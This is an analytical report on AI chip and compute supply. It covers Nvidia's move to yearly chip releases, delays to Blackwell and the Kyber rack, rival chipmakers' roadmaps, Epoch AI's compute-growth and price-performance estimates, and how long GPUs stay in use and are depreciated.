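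The largest miss concerns training runs. The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, checked the scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found compute growth mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Its best guess was that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, although it stressed that companies disclose too little to be sure. OpenAI had about as much compute as Dean expected, so the miss, if real, came from how companies used their chips rather than from the forecast of supply.

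In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI underestimated growth in the power available for AI, the input it expected to run short first. It projected that the power capacity of AI data centers in the United States would grow 47% a year from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023, which implies about 6.5 gigawatts by the end of 2025. Epoch AI has since estimated that 72% of AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States. Applying that share to 20 to 30 gigawatts worldwide gives 14 to 22 gigawatts, two to three times the projection. Epoch AI had deliberately used conservative estimates, based partly on what electric utilities expected to build.

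"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" projected that chip production would grow 30% to 100% a year. Growth has stayed within that range so far, with packaging capacity growing near the upper end. The analysis also forecast a training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP, which is not yet resolved. The largest run that Epoch AI lists in its 2026 overview, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute would have to grow another 400-fold, which would take a little over four years at the fourfold yearly growth that the analysis assumed.

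## Whether new chips have arrived every year

Nvidia has kept its promise in the sense that customers have received a new or improved AI chip every year: the H200 in 2024, Blackwell Ultra in 2025 and Rubin in 2026. New architectures still arrive almost two years apart. The next upgrade, Rubin Ultra, is due in 2027, but analysts report that the rack Nvidia designed for it will not be ready until 2028.

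### Announcements, shipments and revenue

Nvidia first puts a chip's name on a roadmap, later presents the finished design, then ships early units, and finally sells enough of the chips to show in its revenue. The table separates these stages. The shipment dates for the two Blackwell generations come from Epoch AI's sales data.

| Product | First announced | Promised for | First shipments | First large revenue (quarter ending) |
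|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (GB200) | March 2024 | Late 2024 | Late 2024 | January 2025 |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | June 2024 | 2025 | Second quarter of 2025 | October 2025 at the latest |
| Rubin | June 2024, in detail January 2026 | 2026 | Summer 2026 | October 2026 |
| Rubin Ultra | June 2024 | 2027 | – | – |
| Feynman | March 2025 | 2028 | – | – |

Blackwell first shipped in volume in the quarter to January 2025, when it brought in $11 billion. Rubin reached volume shipments 21 months later. On the old schedule, Blackwell first shipped about two years after the H100, so the wait for a new architecture has shortened by a few months at most. Gaps between architectures varied by more than that before the schedule changed.

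The GB300 upgrade appears in Epoch AI's data only about six months after GB200, and buyers then waited more than a year for Rubin. One reason for the uneven gaps is that production problems had delayed Blackwell while its successor stayed on schedule. Eberly reports in *NVIDIA Continues Maximizing on AI Datacenter Growth and Infrastructure Demand* that by the quarter to October 2025, GB300 was driving a 56% yearly rise in Nvidia's sales of computing products.

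### How quickly Rubin reached customers

Nvidia presented all six chips of the Rubin platform at the CES trade show in January 2026 (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin*). It said then that Rubin was "in full production", but had recorded no revenue from it by late July. In its August results, Nvidia (2026) again called the platform "now in full production", but also "ramping into full production", with racks running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius. "Full production" can mean only that TSMC is making the dies in quantity, which happens months before customers receive working racks, so the phrase is a poor guide to when a chip adds computing power.

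Nvidia's inventories grew from $21.4 billion in January to $31.6 billion in late July, which is consistent with the company building systems that it could not yet count as sales. Stockpiles of scarce memory could also explain part of the rise.

Nvidia called Rubin's sales ramp the fastest of any product in its history, according to Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the November earnings call. The ramp was the fastest in dollars, but Nvidia had also grown, and Rubin supplied 19% of data-center revenue, compared with 31% for Blackwell in its first volume quarter.

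At $40 billion per gigawatt, Rubin's $20 billion of revenue corresponds to half a gigawatt. That is about 147,000 GPUs, or 1.3 million H100-equivalents.

*What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies put Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they had needed for Blackwell. Rubin reuses Oberon, the rack design that Nvidia introduced with the GB200, so technicians already knew how to install and cool it. Smaller steps between generations therefore shorten deployment, though by weeks rather than months.

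Buyers get new chips at different times. According to Eastmoney, Kress told investors that Nvidia charges all customers the same prices and allocates supply based on whether they have a site and financing ready. A company whose building is behind schedule may therefore receive Rubin well after its official release.

Some Rubin deliveries have also slipped. In late November the investment bank Nomura cut its estimate of Rubin-family chips for 2026 from 2.02 million to 1.63 million, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026). Nomura blamed low yields of HBM4 memory, limited packaging capacity at TSMC, and the difficulty of cooling denser systems. It expects customers to receive most of the missing systems early in 2027:

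| NVL72 racks | Earlier forecast | November forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 62,000 | 60,000 |
| 2027 | 66,000 | 75,000 |
| Two-year total | 128,000 | 135,000 |

Even 1.63 million chips would fill only about 22,600 racks, so by Nomura's figures, most of the racks Nvidia sells in 2026 contain Blackwell chips. The chip estimate is also hard to reconcile with revenue that implies roughly 147,000 Rubin GPUs sold by October. Nomura may be counting chips when they leave the packaging line, some time before Nvidia sells them in finished racks.

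### The Blackwell problems of 2024

In August 2024 the news site The Information reported that Nvidia had warned Microsoft that Blackwell would be at least three months late because of a design flaw. Nvidia confirmed part of this later that month, saying it had changed the chip's mask, the template used to print its circuits, to improve the yield, which is the share of chips that work. It expected to increase production in the quarter ending in January 2025. In October Huang said that the chip had functioned but a flaw had kept the yield low, and that the flaw was entirely Nvidia's fault.

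Analysts at SemiAnalysis traced the problem to packaging. Blackwell was Nvidia's first GPU with two processor dies, and small silicon bridges in the layer beneath them carry data between the two. Silicon expands less than the surrounding materials when heated, so the package could warp and break the connections. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia had to redesign the bridges and the uppermost wiring of the dies. Nvidia has confirmed the low yield and the new mask, but the warping explanation comes from SemiAnalysis.

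The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that overheating, leaks in the liquid cooling and software faults had also slowed deliveries of Nvidia's first 72-GPU racks, but that its suppliers had since overcome these problems.

Nvidia still shipped some Blackwell chips in 2024, so a check by calendar year would show no delay. But on a yearly schedule, a three-month delay takes up a quarter of the time between releases.

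### The reported delay to the Kyber rack

Nvidia designed the Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra. Current Oberon racks link 72 GPU packages, using copper cables to connect GPU trays to switch trays. Kyber would link 144 packages in upright trays and replace most of the cables with a large multi-layer circuit board called the midplane. The GPU trays and switch trays would plug into the midplane at right angles to each other.

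In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia's Kyber rack had slipped from 2027 to 2028 because the midplane "remains challenging from a manufacturability standpoint", according to The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*. Going back to cables would be difficult. Miami Herald's *Nvidia's reported AI delay gives rivals an opening* cites SemiAnalysis' estimate that a 144-GPU rack would need more than 20,000 cables, which would add over 30% to its weight and degrade the signals.

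Nvidia's fallback was to join two Oberon racks into one system. The Next Web reports that cloud companies objected to the design and the work of running it, and that Nvidia dropped the plan. SemiAnalysis also expected a larger system, which links eight racks with optical cables, to be delayed or to ship in very small volumes.

Nvidia may also have changed the Rubin Ultra chip. Its published plan puts four dies in each package. After Nvidia's March 2026 conference, Wccftech reported a rumor that the company would instead put two dies in each package and place the packages in pairs on a board, to reach the same total performance. SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia had scrapped the more powerful version of Rubin Ultra, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year*. If these reports are correct, a Rubin Ultra package would have no more dies than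 a Rubin package.

Nvidia disputes the reports and told the press that "our roadmap is intact". But Huang did not address the Kyber delay when he promised "giant amounts" of Rubin that month, according to *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026). *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reports both Nvidia's denial and the view of suppliers in Taiwan that a Kyber delay was unlikely to alter the chip roadmap. In November the company again gave 2027 as the date for Rubin Ultra and 2028 for Feynman.

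| Claim | Who makes it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kyber will arrive in 2028 because the midplane is hard to make | SemiAnalysis | Analysts' report, denied by Nvidia |
| Nvidia has canceled the two-rack fallback | SemiAnalysis | Analysts' report |
| Rubin Ultra will have two dies per package | Wccftech | Rumor |
| A Kyber delay would leave the chip roadmap unchanged | Suppliers in Taiwan | Unnamed sources |
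| The roadmap is intact and Rubin Ultra will come in 2027 | Nvidia | Company statement about the future |

SemiAnalysis and Nvidia could both be right. Nvidia could sell Rubin Ultra in Oberon racks in 2027 and add the 144-GPU Kyber rack a year later, which would meet the roadmap's date but without much of the planned product. Without Kyber, a site at its power limit would gain little from Rubin Ultra except the extra memory.

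A longer delay could also affect Feynman. The largest system planned for that generation has 1,152 GPUs, the number that eight Kyber racks would hold.

Nvidia's promises are harder to check because the meaning of its product names changes. In late 2025 it said that one Kyber rack would hold 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs by 2027, Wccftech reported. Nvidia was counting dies at the time, SemiAnalysis explains, so 576 GPUs meant 144 packages with four dies each. By March 2026 "NVL576" had become the name of a system spread over several racks, according to Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*. That system has eight Oberon racks of 72 packages each, so the same name now describes 576 packages, four times as many as before.

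Nvidia can release new chips every year and still change which ones it releases, and one planned product has already missed its date. In September 2025, Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a chip for the first stage of inference, in which a model processes the user's request. Patel, Nishball and Chen (2025) called it a "game changer" in *Another Giant Leap*, but Nvidia had taken it off the roadmap by the following spring. Zuhair reports in *NVIDIA's Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap* that inference chips based on technology from the company Groq replaced it and that CPX may return with Feynman.

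The Blackwell and Kyber problems both arose in joining parts, two dies in a package for Blackwell and 144 packages in a rack for Kyber. Nvidia now gets much of its improvement from larger packages and racks, so its schedule increasingly depends on manufacturers of boards, cables and cooling equipment, whose work does not speed up when a new processor is ready.

### Nvidia after Jensen Huang

Huang, who set the yearly schedule, no longer runs Nvidia. The company announced on 12 November 2026 that he had resigned as president, chief executive and board member with immediate effect. Kress became interim chief executive while remaining chief financial officer, and the board began searching for a permanent successor. Kerravala reports that on the earnings call five days later, board chair Harvey Jones told investors that the resignation followed a disclosure of personal behavior inconsistent with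 the company's code of conduct, and that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang.

Jones said in the first announcement that he expected the product roadmap to continue without interruption. In the November results, Nvidia quoted Kress as saying that "our roadmap is on track". Both had strong reasons to reassure customers and shareholders. Nvidia's shares had fallen more than 36% in a month, and the company postponed the detailed quarterly filing it usually publishes with its results, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*.

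The quarter's results are weak evidence about the change in leadership, because the quarter ended before Huang left. Kerravala argues that the raised sales forecast is better evidence, and concludes that Nvidia can carry out its existing plans but has yet to show who will choose the next ones. Lead times support this view. Engineers must already have done most of the work on Rubin Ultra, and Nvidia has placed orders that extend into Feynman's release year. A new chief executive would have more influence over the chips after Feynman, and over whether Nvidia keeps a yearly schedule.

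### The schedules of other chipmakers

AMD announced its own yearly roadmap in June 2024, one day after Huang's Computex speech. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centers and cloud customers, so they have less reason to publish dates years ahead. Huawei and Meta have announced ambitious schedules, but most of their chips have not been released yet. The table gives the actual or planned date of each chip's first availability to customers.

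| Company | Recent and planned chips | New or improved chip every year? | New architecture every year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | H200 (2024), Blackwell Ultra (2025), Rubin (2026) | Yes | No, about every 21 months |
| AMD | MI325X (late 2024), MI350 (mid-2025), MI450 (planned for late 2026), MI500 (planned for 2027) | Yes, through 2025 | Planned from 2025 on |
| Google | TPU v5p (December 2023), v6e (December 2024), v7 (November 2025) | Yes | Yes, through 2025 |
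| Amazon | Trainium2 (December 2024), Trainium3 (December 2025) | Yes, in 2024 and 2025 | Yes, in 2024 and 2025 |
| Huawei | Ascend 910C (2025), 950 (planned for 2026), 960 (planned for 2027), 970 (planned for 2028) | Planned | Planned from 2026 on |
| Meta | MTIA 300, 400, 450 and 500 (2026 to 2027, partly planned) | Planned, about every six months | Unclear |

AMD's plan is more demanding than Nvidia's. The MI325X was an upgrade with more memory, like the H200, but AMD gave the MI350 a new architecture and intends to do the same for the MI450 and the MI500. Wccftech places the MI500 in the second half of 2027, when it would compete with Rubin Ultra. The MI450 is also the first chip AMD has designed for its own large rack, Helios. AMD therefore now faces the kind of work that delayed Nvidia's first 72-GPU racks.

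Google has come closest to releasing a new architecture every year, with gaps of 12 and 11 months between its last three generations. It also has longer experience with linked systems, as its TPUs worked at rack scale before Nvidia's GB200 did, according to Chu and colleagues. The Miami Herald reports that, if Kyber is late, SemiAnalysis says Google's TPUv8i and AMD's MI500X could overtake Rubin Ultra in the number of chips they can link.

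Amazon released Trainium2 more than two years after the first Trainium, and Trainium3 one year after that. A single one-year gap is not enough to establish a yearly schedule, and Amazon gave no date for Trainium4 when it previewed the chip at Trainium3's release.

Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, promised in September 2025 to release a new Ascend generation about once a year and double its computing power each time. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions, planned for early and late 2026, which use the same processor die with different memory. Counting them as two releases would overstate how often Huawei designs a new processor. US export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC and foreign HBM, so it depends on Chinese factories and its own memory, and it could supply little compute even if it releases every chip on schedule.

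In March 2026, Meta set out a plan for four generations of its MTIA chips in about two years. Meta uses the chips for its own services, such as recommending content, and still buys heavily from Nvidia. According to Eastmoney, Kress told investors in November that Meta planned to expand its use of Rubin to support its Muse agent.

These dates show how often a company introduces a chip, but not how many chips it delivers. For example, Epoch AI estimates that the compute in Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because Broadcom shipped more chips. Those shipments totaled 2 million H100-equivalents, about one and a half times what Rubin supplied in its first quarter of volume sales.

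## What measured compute growth shows since the change

The supply of compute has not clearly grown faster since Nvidia began releasing chips every year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. That is much slower than in 2023, when it grew roughly 6 times, but slightly faster than the growth in the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips between 2019 and 2024, which was about 2.3 times a year.

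### New capacity since 2024

Epoch AI published the 2.5 figure in October in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026). It links the faster growth of 2023 to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, after which companies rushed to buy H100s. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the slowing is not statistically significant, and Epoch AI suggests it may reflect a lull between chip generations. By the end of July 2026, Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales, so its customers were still buying Blackwell chips that were no faster at 8 bits than those of late 2024.

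During such a lull, compute sales can grow only if factories make more chips. Recent growth fits this pattern. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom helped sustain the 2.5x growth rate by doubling its TPU compute shipments in one quarter, and most of that increase came from larger volume. Nvidia's revenue implies that its compute sales grew only 2.2 to 2.3 times in the year to October 2026, even including the first Rubin chips. If a lull explains the slowing, growth should recover in 2027 as Rubin replaces Blackwell.

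### Why an earlier estimate was higher

Epoch AI previously estimated growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It fitted that trend to quarterly sales, although the headline describes it as growth in total available capacity. Both estimates therefore measure new capacity and differ mainly in the years they cover. The table divides the quarterly sales estimates into three periods and compares only companies with data at both ends of each period.

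| Period | Companies | New capacity per quarter (H100-equivalents) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2022 to first quarter of 2023 | Nvidia | 71,000 to 92,000 | 1.4 times |
| First quarter of 2023 to first quarter of 2024 | Nvidia and Google | 117,000 to 693,000 | 5.9 times |
| First quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025 | All tracked companies | 925,000 to 3.9 million | 2.6 times |

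The 3.3 rate averages a slow year, a surge and the steadier growth that followed. It describes none of the three periods well.

Gaps in the early data may also have raised it. The data include Google only from late 2022, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024, so the total jumps when these companies are added. Epoch AI expects this to have little effect on the trend because it estimates that the late entrants accounted for less than 10% of chip production in early 2024. But its quarterly table shows them supplying about 25% of the compute sold in the first quarter of that year. From the second quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, the tracked total grew by a factor of 3.4 a year, while Nvidia's sales alone grew by a factor of 2.9. The 2.5 estimate avoids this problem because the data cover all these companies from 2024 on.

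### The pace before the yearly schedule

The best baseline is Epoch AI's estimate that the installed computing power of Nvidia chips grew by a factor of 2.3 a year from 2019 to 2024, with a 90% interval of 2.2 to 2.5. Epoch split Nvidia's data-center revenue among chip types in the proportions seen in known computing clusters and converted the revenue into chip counts. It then allowed three months for installation and subtracted chips that had probably failed. Changing the assumptions about delays, prices and failures hardly affected the result, and using yearly instead of quarterly data lowered the growth factor only to 2.1.

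The estimate is less reliable for single years because the known clusters cover only about a fifth of Nvidia's sales. It shows that the installed stock grew about 1.7 times in 2023 and 2.7 times in 2024, but the newer sales data show the surge in 2023. The two methods agree better on the total. The older estimate is about 3.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, and the sales data show about 4.2 million sold since the start of 2022, excluding Blackwell.

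A fair comparison would follow one company through a full cycle, from one architecture's peak to the next one's arrival. Nvidia's new capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 a year from early 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, while Blackwell was replacing Hopper. Including the slower year to October 2026 lowers the average to about 2.4, compared with 2.3 before the change. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

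### Price-performance rises in spurts

Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grows 49% a year. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it divided the combined performance of 24 kinds of chip by buyers' inflation-adjusted spending on them. It then fitted a constant growth rate to the 12 quarters.

Measured performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year. Chips bought in 2024 delivered on average 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 delivered 91% more than those bought in 2024. The table combines Epoch AI's figures for each chip into quarterly averages.

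| Quarter | Blackwell's share of spending | Average performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | None | 0.92 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | None | 0.98 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | None | 1.03 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 20% | 1.29 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 47% | 1.60 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 72% | 2.27 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 79% | 2.32 |

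Average performance per dollar climbed as buyers moved to Blackwell and almost stopped rising once Blackwell had most of the market. It changed little for individual chips. The GB200's performance per dollar rose about 2% over the five quarters, entirely because of the inflation adjustment. Epoch AI assumes one fixed price for most chips, so the data would miss a later discount, but a discount would have to be very large to match the gain from a new architecture.

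New architectures thus determine when performance per dollar rises. They don't necessarily make it rise faster in the long run, because the average rate also depends on the size of each step and the time between steps. Epoch AI compares the GB300 with the P100 from 2016. In 2025 dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much but is roughly 200 times as powerful, so it delivers 37 times the performance per dollar. That is also growth of 49% a year over nine years. The match may be partly a coincidence, since the comparison covers only two chips. Growth since 2023 looks faster than Epoch AI's broader long-run trend of 32% a year, or a doubling every 2.5 years.

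The 90% interval for yearly growth, 36% to 66%, probably understates the uncertainty. It comes from resampling the 12 quarters, but nearly all the growth came from a single event, the move to Blackwell. A larger or smaller gain from the next generation would change the trend by more than can be estimated from the quarterly data. Rubin's gain looks smaller so far. It provides 1.3 to 1.6 times as much 8-bit compute per dollar as Blackwell Ultra, while the first Blackwell chips provided 1.7 times as much as the H100 at the prices in Epoch AI's sales data.

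### What the mid-cycle upgrade added

Whether Blackwell Ultra contributed to the spurt depends on the measure. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each value, so a chip that doubles its speed when the bits are halved gets the same score at both sizes. Blackwell doubles its speed when going from 8 bits to 4, but Blackwell Ultra triples its speed. Blackwell Ultra therefore scores 1.5 times as high as Blackwell, or about 1.3 times as high per dollar.

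At 8 bits, the B300 is no faster than the B200 but costs about $43,000 instead of $37,000, so a dollar buys 14% less compute. For Nvidia's chips alone, performance per dollar grew by a factor of 2.4 between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025 by Epoch AI's measure, but only by a factor of 1.7 at 8 bits.

Buyers still preferred the upgraded GB300, which accounted for more than half of all spending on AI chips by the end of 2025. This suggests that they valued its extra memory and 4-bit speed. Yearly upgrades may have made customers willing to spend more, even where they did not increase the arithmetic each dollar bought.

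The new schedule hasn't made buyers switch generations much faster either. The H100 and the H800, its version for China, made up 42% of the compute Nvidia sold in the fourth quarter of 2022, then 70% and 87% in the next two quarters. Blackwell's share was 41% in the fourth quarter of 2024, then 77% and 87%. The H100 had begun shipping in small numbers in the third quarter of 2022, so Blackwell took over somewhat faster.

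### More chips or better chips

Epoch AI's 2025 study of AI supercomputers attributed their performance growth equally to more chips and better chips, each contributing a factor of 1.6 a year. The study covers 2019 to 2025, so its figures average over several chip generations. Epoch AI also reports that the cost of the leading systems grew 1.9 times a year, doubling every 13 months, so their performance per dollar grew about 1.3 times a year.

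Over shorter periods, the split changes as new architectures come out. The next table uses Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's sales to compare the first three quarters of each year.

| First three quarters | Chips sold | H100-equivalents sold | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.83 million | 0.65 million | 0.78 |
| 2024 | 2.63 million | 2.09 million | 0.79 |
| 2025 | 3.28 million | 5.97 million | 1.82 |

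From 2023 to 2024, Nvidia sold 3.2 times as many chips, but the average chip barely improved, partly because many were H20s, weak chips designed to comply with US export controls on China. From 2024 to 2025, it sold only 25% more chips, but the average chip was 2.3 times as powerful. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold about 3% fewer chips than a year earlier but 2.9 times as much compute.

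Total growth was still similar, at 3.2 times in the first year and 2.9 times in the second. Blackwell kept compute growing at a rate only slightly below the previous year's while growth in spending slowed. Buyers spent 3.2 times as much on Nvidia's chips in 2024 as in 2023, but only 1.8 times as much in 2025 as in 2024.

Without Blackwell, growth in 2025 would probably have been lower, though not by the full factor of 2.3, because each Blackwell chip has two processor dies instead of one. Nvidia sold about twice as many dies in 2025 as in 2024, and each die was 1.4 times as powerful. If TSMC had made that many Hopper dies instead, and Nvidia had found buyers for the chips, the compute sold would still have roughly doubled.

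Over the two years, the number of chips doubled each year on average, and performance per chip grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year, close to the 1.6 from the supercomputer study. Chips have therefore improved at about their old pace since the change, and the number of chips has grown faster than it did in the leading supercomputers.

### The largest data centers

Individual sites have grown faster than total chip sales. According to Epoch AI, the record for the most computing power at one AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3 times a year. These are some of the record holders:

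| Date | Site | Owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion | Google | 80,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | SpaceX (xAI) | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |

The power used by the largest sites has doubled every ten months, or 2.3 times a year. Dividing the two rates gives the growth in computing power per watt:

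2^(12/7) ÷ 2^(12/10) ≈ 3.28 ÷ 2.30 ≈ 1.43 times a year

Most of the growth in site size therefore came from more electricity. Compute per watt grew by a factor of 1.43 a year, faster than the long-run rate of about 1.28, but a single change of chip architecture can account for the improvement. Over the 21 months from August 2024 to May 2026, the gain was about 1.9 times, and Epoch AI's power figures for OpenAI's chips imply that a site with only Blackwell chips has 1.8 times the compute per megawatt of one with only Hopper chips. The records cover one transition between architectures, and gains would probably be slower in a period without one.

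Record sites are also a poor measure of total supply. A company can set a record by putting chips at one site instead of spreading them over several, which adds nothing to the world's compute. Many of the largest sites also don't depend on Nvidia's schedule. Google and Amazon, which have their own chips, held four of the nine records between August 2024 and May 2026.

Future records depend on construction dates. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, SpaceX's next site, to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and in November described it as the world's largest. The plans Epoch AI tracks include no larger site until Google's Goodnight campus reaches 2 million in October 2027, followed by Meta's Hyperion with 3.7 million in January 2028. If these sites open on time, the record will have doubled about every 7.4 months on average since August 2024, despite not growing during the 15 months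 between Colossus 2 and Goodnight.

### Inference capacity

Epoch AI bases H100-equivalents on 8-bit arithmetic because developers now widely use that precision. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, which measures inference better by also comparing chips' memory and the communication between chips. The index can therefore reflect mid-cycle upgrades that add memory but no 8-bit speed.

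Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined the index with chip sales data and found that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. So each unit of 8-bit compute supported about 1.8 times as much agentic inference as a year before (4.6 ÷ 2.6).

Faster memory is unlikely to explain this by itself. A Blackwell chip has 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. That is 3.2 terabytes per second per H100-equivalent, slightly less than the H100's 3.35. Blackwell Ultra's larger memory and the faster links in 72-GPU racks are more likely causes.

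Individual systems have improved far more, with a 24-fold gain in agents per megawatt on AA-AgentPerf. A figure for the world's capacity averages over many kinds of chip, including those that were already efficient a year earlier, so it should show much less growth than the most favorable comparison between two systems.

Yearly upgrades are therefore most likely to have raised growth in inference capacity. But Li's result covers only one year, and without the same measurement for the years before 2024, it can't show whether inference capacity is growing faster than it did under the old schedule. Part of the gain also comes from the 72-GPU rack, which Nvidia introduced with a new architecture rather than with an upgrade.

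### Why the schedule's effect is hard to isolate

The most common measure of compute, H100-equivalents, largely fails to capture the products that Nvidia added to its schedule, the H200 and Blackwell Ultra. They could raise growth in this measure only if customers spent more because of them. The new architectures arrived at about the time they would have on the old schedule. Even a clear rise in measured growth since 2024 would therefore reveal little about the effect of yearly releases.

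The surge of 2023 also makes the comparison harder. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's revenue from computing products rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2023 to $38.9 billion the next year. Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2024, the compute Nvidia sold grew 6.2 times. Spending grew 5.7 times, while compute per dollar rose only 9%. The surge came almost entirely from demand, so the slower growth since then doesn't mean yearly releases failed. But that demand can't be neatly separated from the arrival of the H100, since customers might have spent less if Nvidia had offered only the A100.

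Even a real effect would be small compared with these swings. If shorter waits gave buyers the one-time gain of about 22% calculated earlier, spread over two years, compute growth would rise from 2.3 times a year to about 2.5. Epoch AI's estimates before and after the change differ by that amount. But 2.5 is the upper end of the earlier estimate's interval, and the two series differ in methods, number precision and the companies they cover. So the data are consistent with yearly releases having delivered all of the expected gain or none of it.

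Sales data so far cover the full replacement of Hopper by Blackwell but only the first quarter of Rubin. Data from more quarters will help less than data from more chip generations, because all the quarters between two architectures reflect the same step. A better test would compare complete cycles, from one architecture's takeover to the next, and measure inference capacity as well as arithmetic. If Nvidia keeps to its roadmap, the cycle from Rubin to Feynman will finish in 2028 at the earliest.

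## How long older chips stay in use

Growth in new capacity adds fully to the stock of compute only if older chips keep running. If yearly releases make old chips worthless sooner, buyers must spend part of each year's budget on replacing computing power they already had. The stock changes each year as follows:

Next year's stock = this year's stock − retirements + new chips

If sales of computing power grow 2.5 times a year, as they have since 2024, halving the life of every chip from six years to three reduces the total in use by only 6%. Suppose chipmakers sell 100 units of computing power this year and 250 next year. If every chip runs for exactly three years, the total in use this year is 156 units: 100 from this year, 40 from last year and 16 from the year before. Next year owners retire the oldest 16 units and add 250, which brings the total to 390. If every chip runs for six years,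 the total starts at 166, owners retire only 1 unit, and the total grows to 415.

The effect is much larger when sales grow slowly:

| Yearly growth in new capacity | Stock lost if chips last 3 years instead of 6 | Share of new chips that replace old ones (3-year life) | Share of new chips that replace old ones (6-year life) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 6% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 1.5 times | 23% | 30% | 9% |
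| 1.2 times | 37% | 58% | 33% |
| None | 50% | 100% | 100% |

If sales stayed at 100 units a year from now on and chips lasted three years, the stock would grow for two years and then level off at 300 units. If they lasted six years, it would grow for five years and level off at 600.

Fast growth also reduces old chips to a small share of total computing power before they stop working. Epoch AI found that a generation of Nvidia chips falls below half of the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips about four years after its introduction. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, the share of the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, fell from 62% to 21%. The computing power of the Ampere chips fell by about 7%, an estimate that depends on assumed failure rates. Their share shrank mainly because the computing power of the newer Hopper generation grew more than sixfold.

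Hopper's share of the total computing power Nvidia had sold also fell below half within four years. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold 13 million H100-equivalents. The 4 million Hopper chips it sold outside China make up less than a third of that total, and its sales in China were too small to raise Hopper's share to half.

### Physical wear

Few chips seem to wear out within six years. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites records from Delta, a computing cluster at the American supercomputing center NCSA, where technicians replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s per year. These rates are weak evidence about older chips because they come from only six replaced cards, and the H100 records cover less than five months.

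Some critics cite a failure rate of 9% a year, based on Meta's report on training Llama 3. Meta counted 220 interruptions from faulty GPUs or memory during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Zeoli points out that these were interrupted jobs, not replaced cards, and that a restart resolves most memory errors.

Cloud companies have usually retired chips that still worked. Microsoft's Azure removed the V100 after eight years, and Google Cloud removed the P100 after nine. A month before Azure retired the V100, Nvidia dropped it from new versions of CUDA, its programming software. The end of software support can therefore limit how long a chip stays in use, even if the hardware still works.

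### The dispute over accounting lives

When a company buys servers, it spreads their cost over the years it expects to use them, a practice called depreciation. Servers that cost $1 billion add about $333 million a year to expenses if spread over three years, or about $167 million a year over six. The longer period raises profits in the early years, although the company has paid the same amount of cash.

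Sean (2026), in *GPU Depreciation Explained*, compares the periods in the latest annual reports, which cover all servers rather than GPUs alone:

| Company | Stated life of servers | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6 years, or 5 for some | From 5 to 6 in 2024, then back to 5 for some in 2025 |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | Most raised to 5.5 in 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally 6 years | None in the latest report |
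| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | None in the latest report |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | From 5 to 6 in 2023 |

On 1 January 2025, Amazon shortened the useful life it assumes for servers, while Meta lengthened its own estimate. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attribute the change to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI, and put the extra depreciation for 2025 at $1.4 billion. Meta's change reduced its depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised its net income by $2.59 billion, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*.

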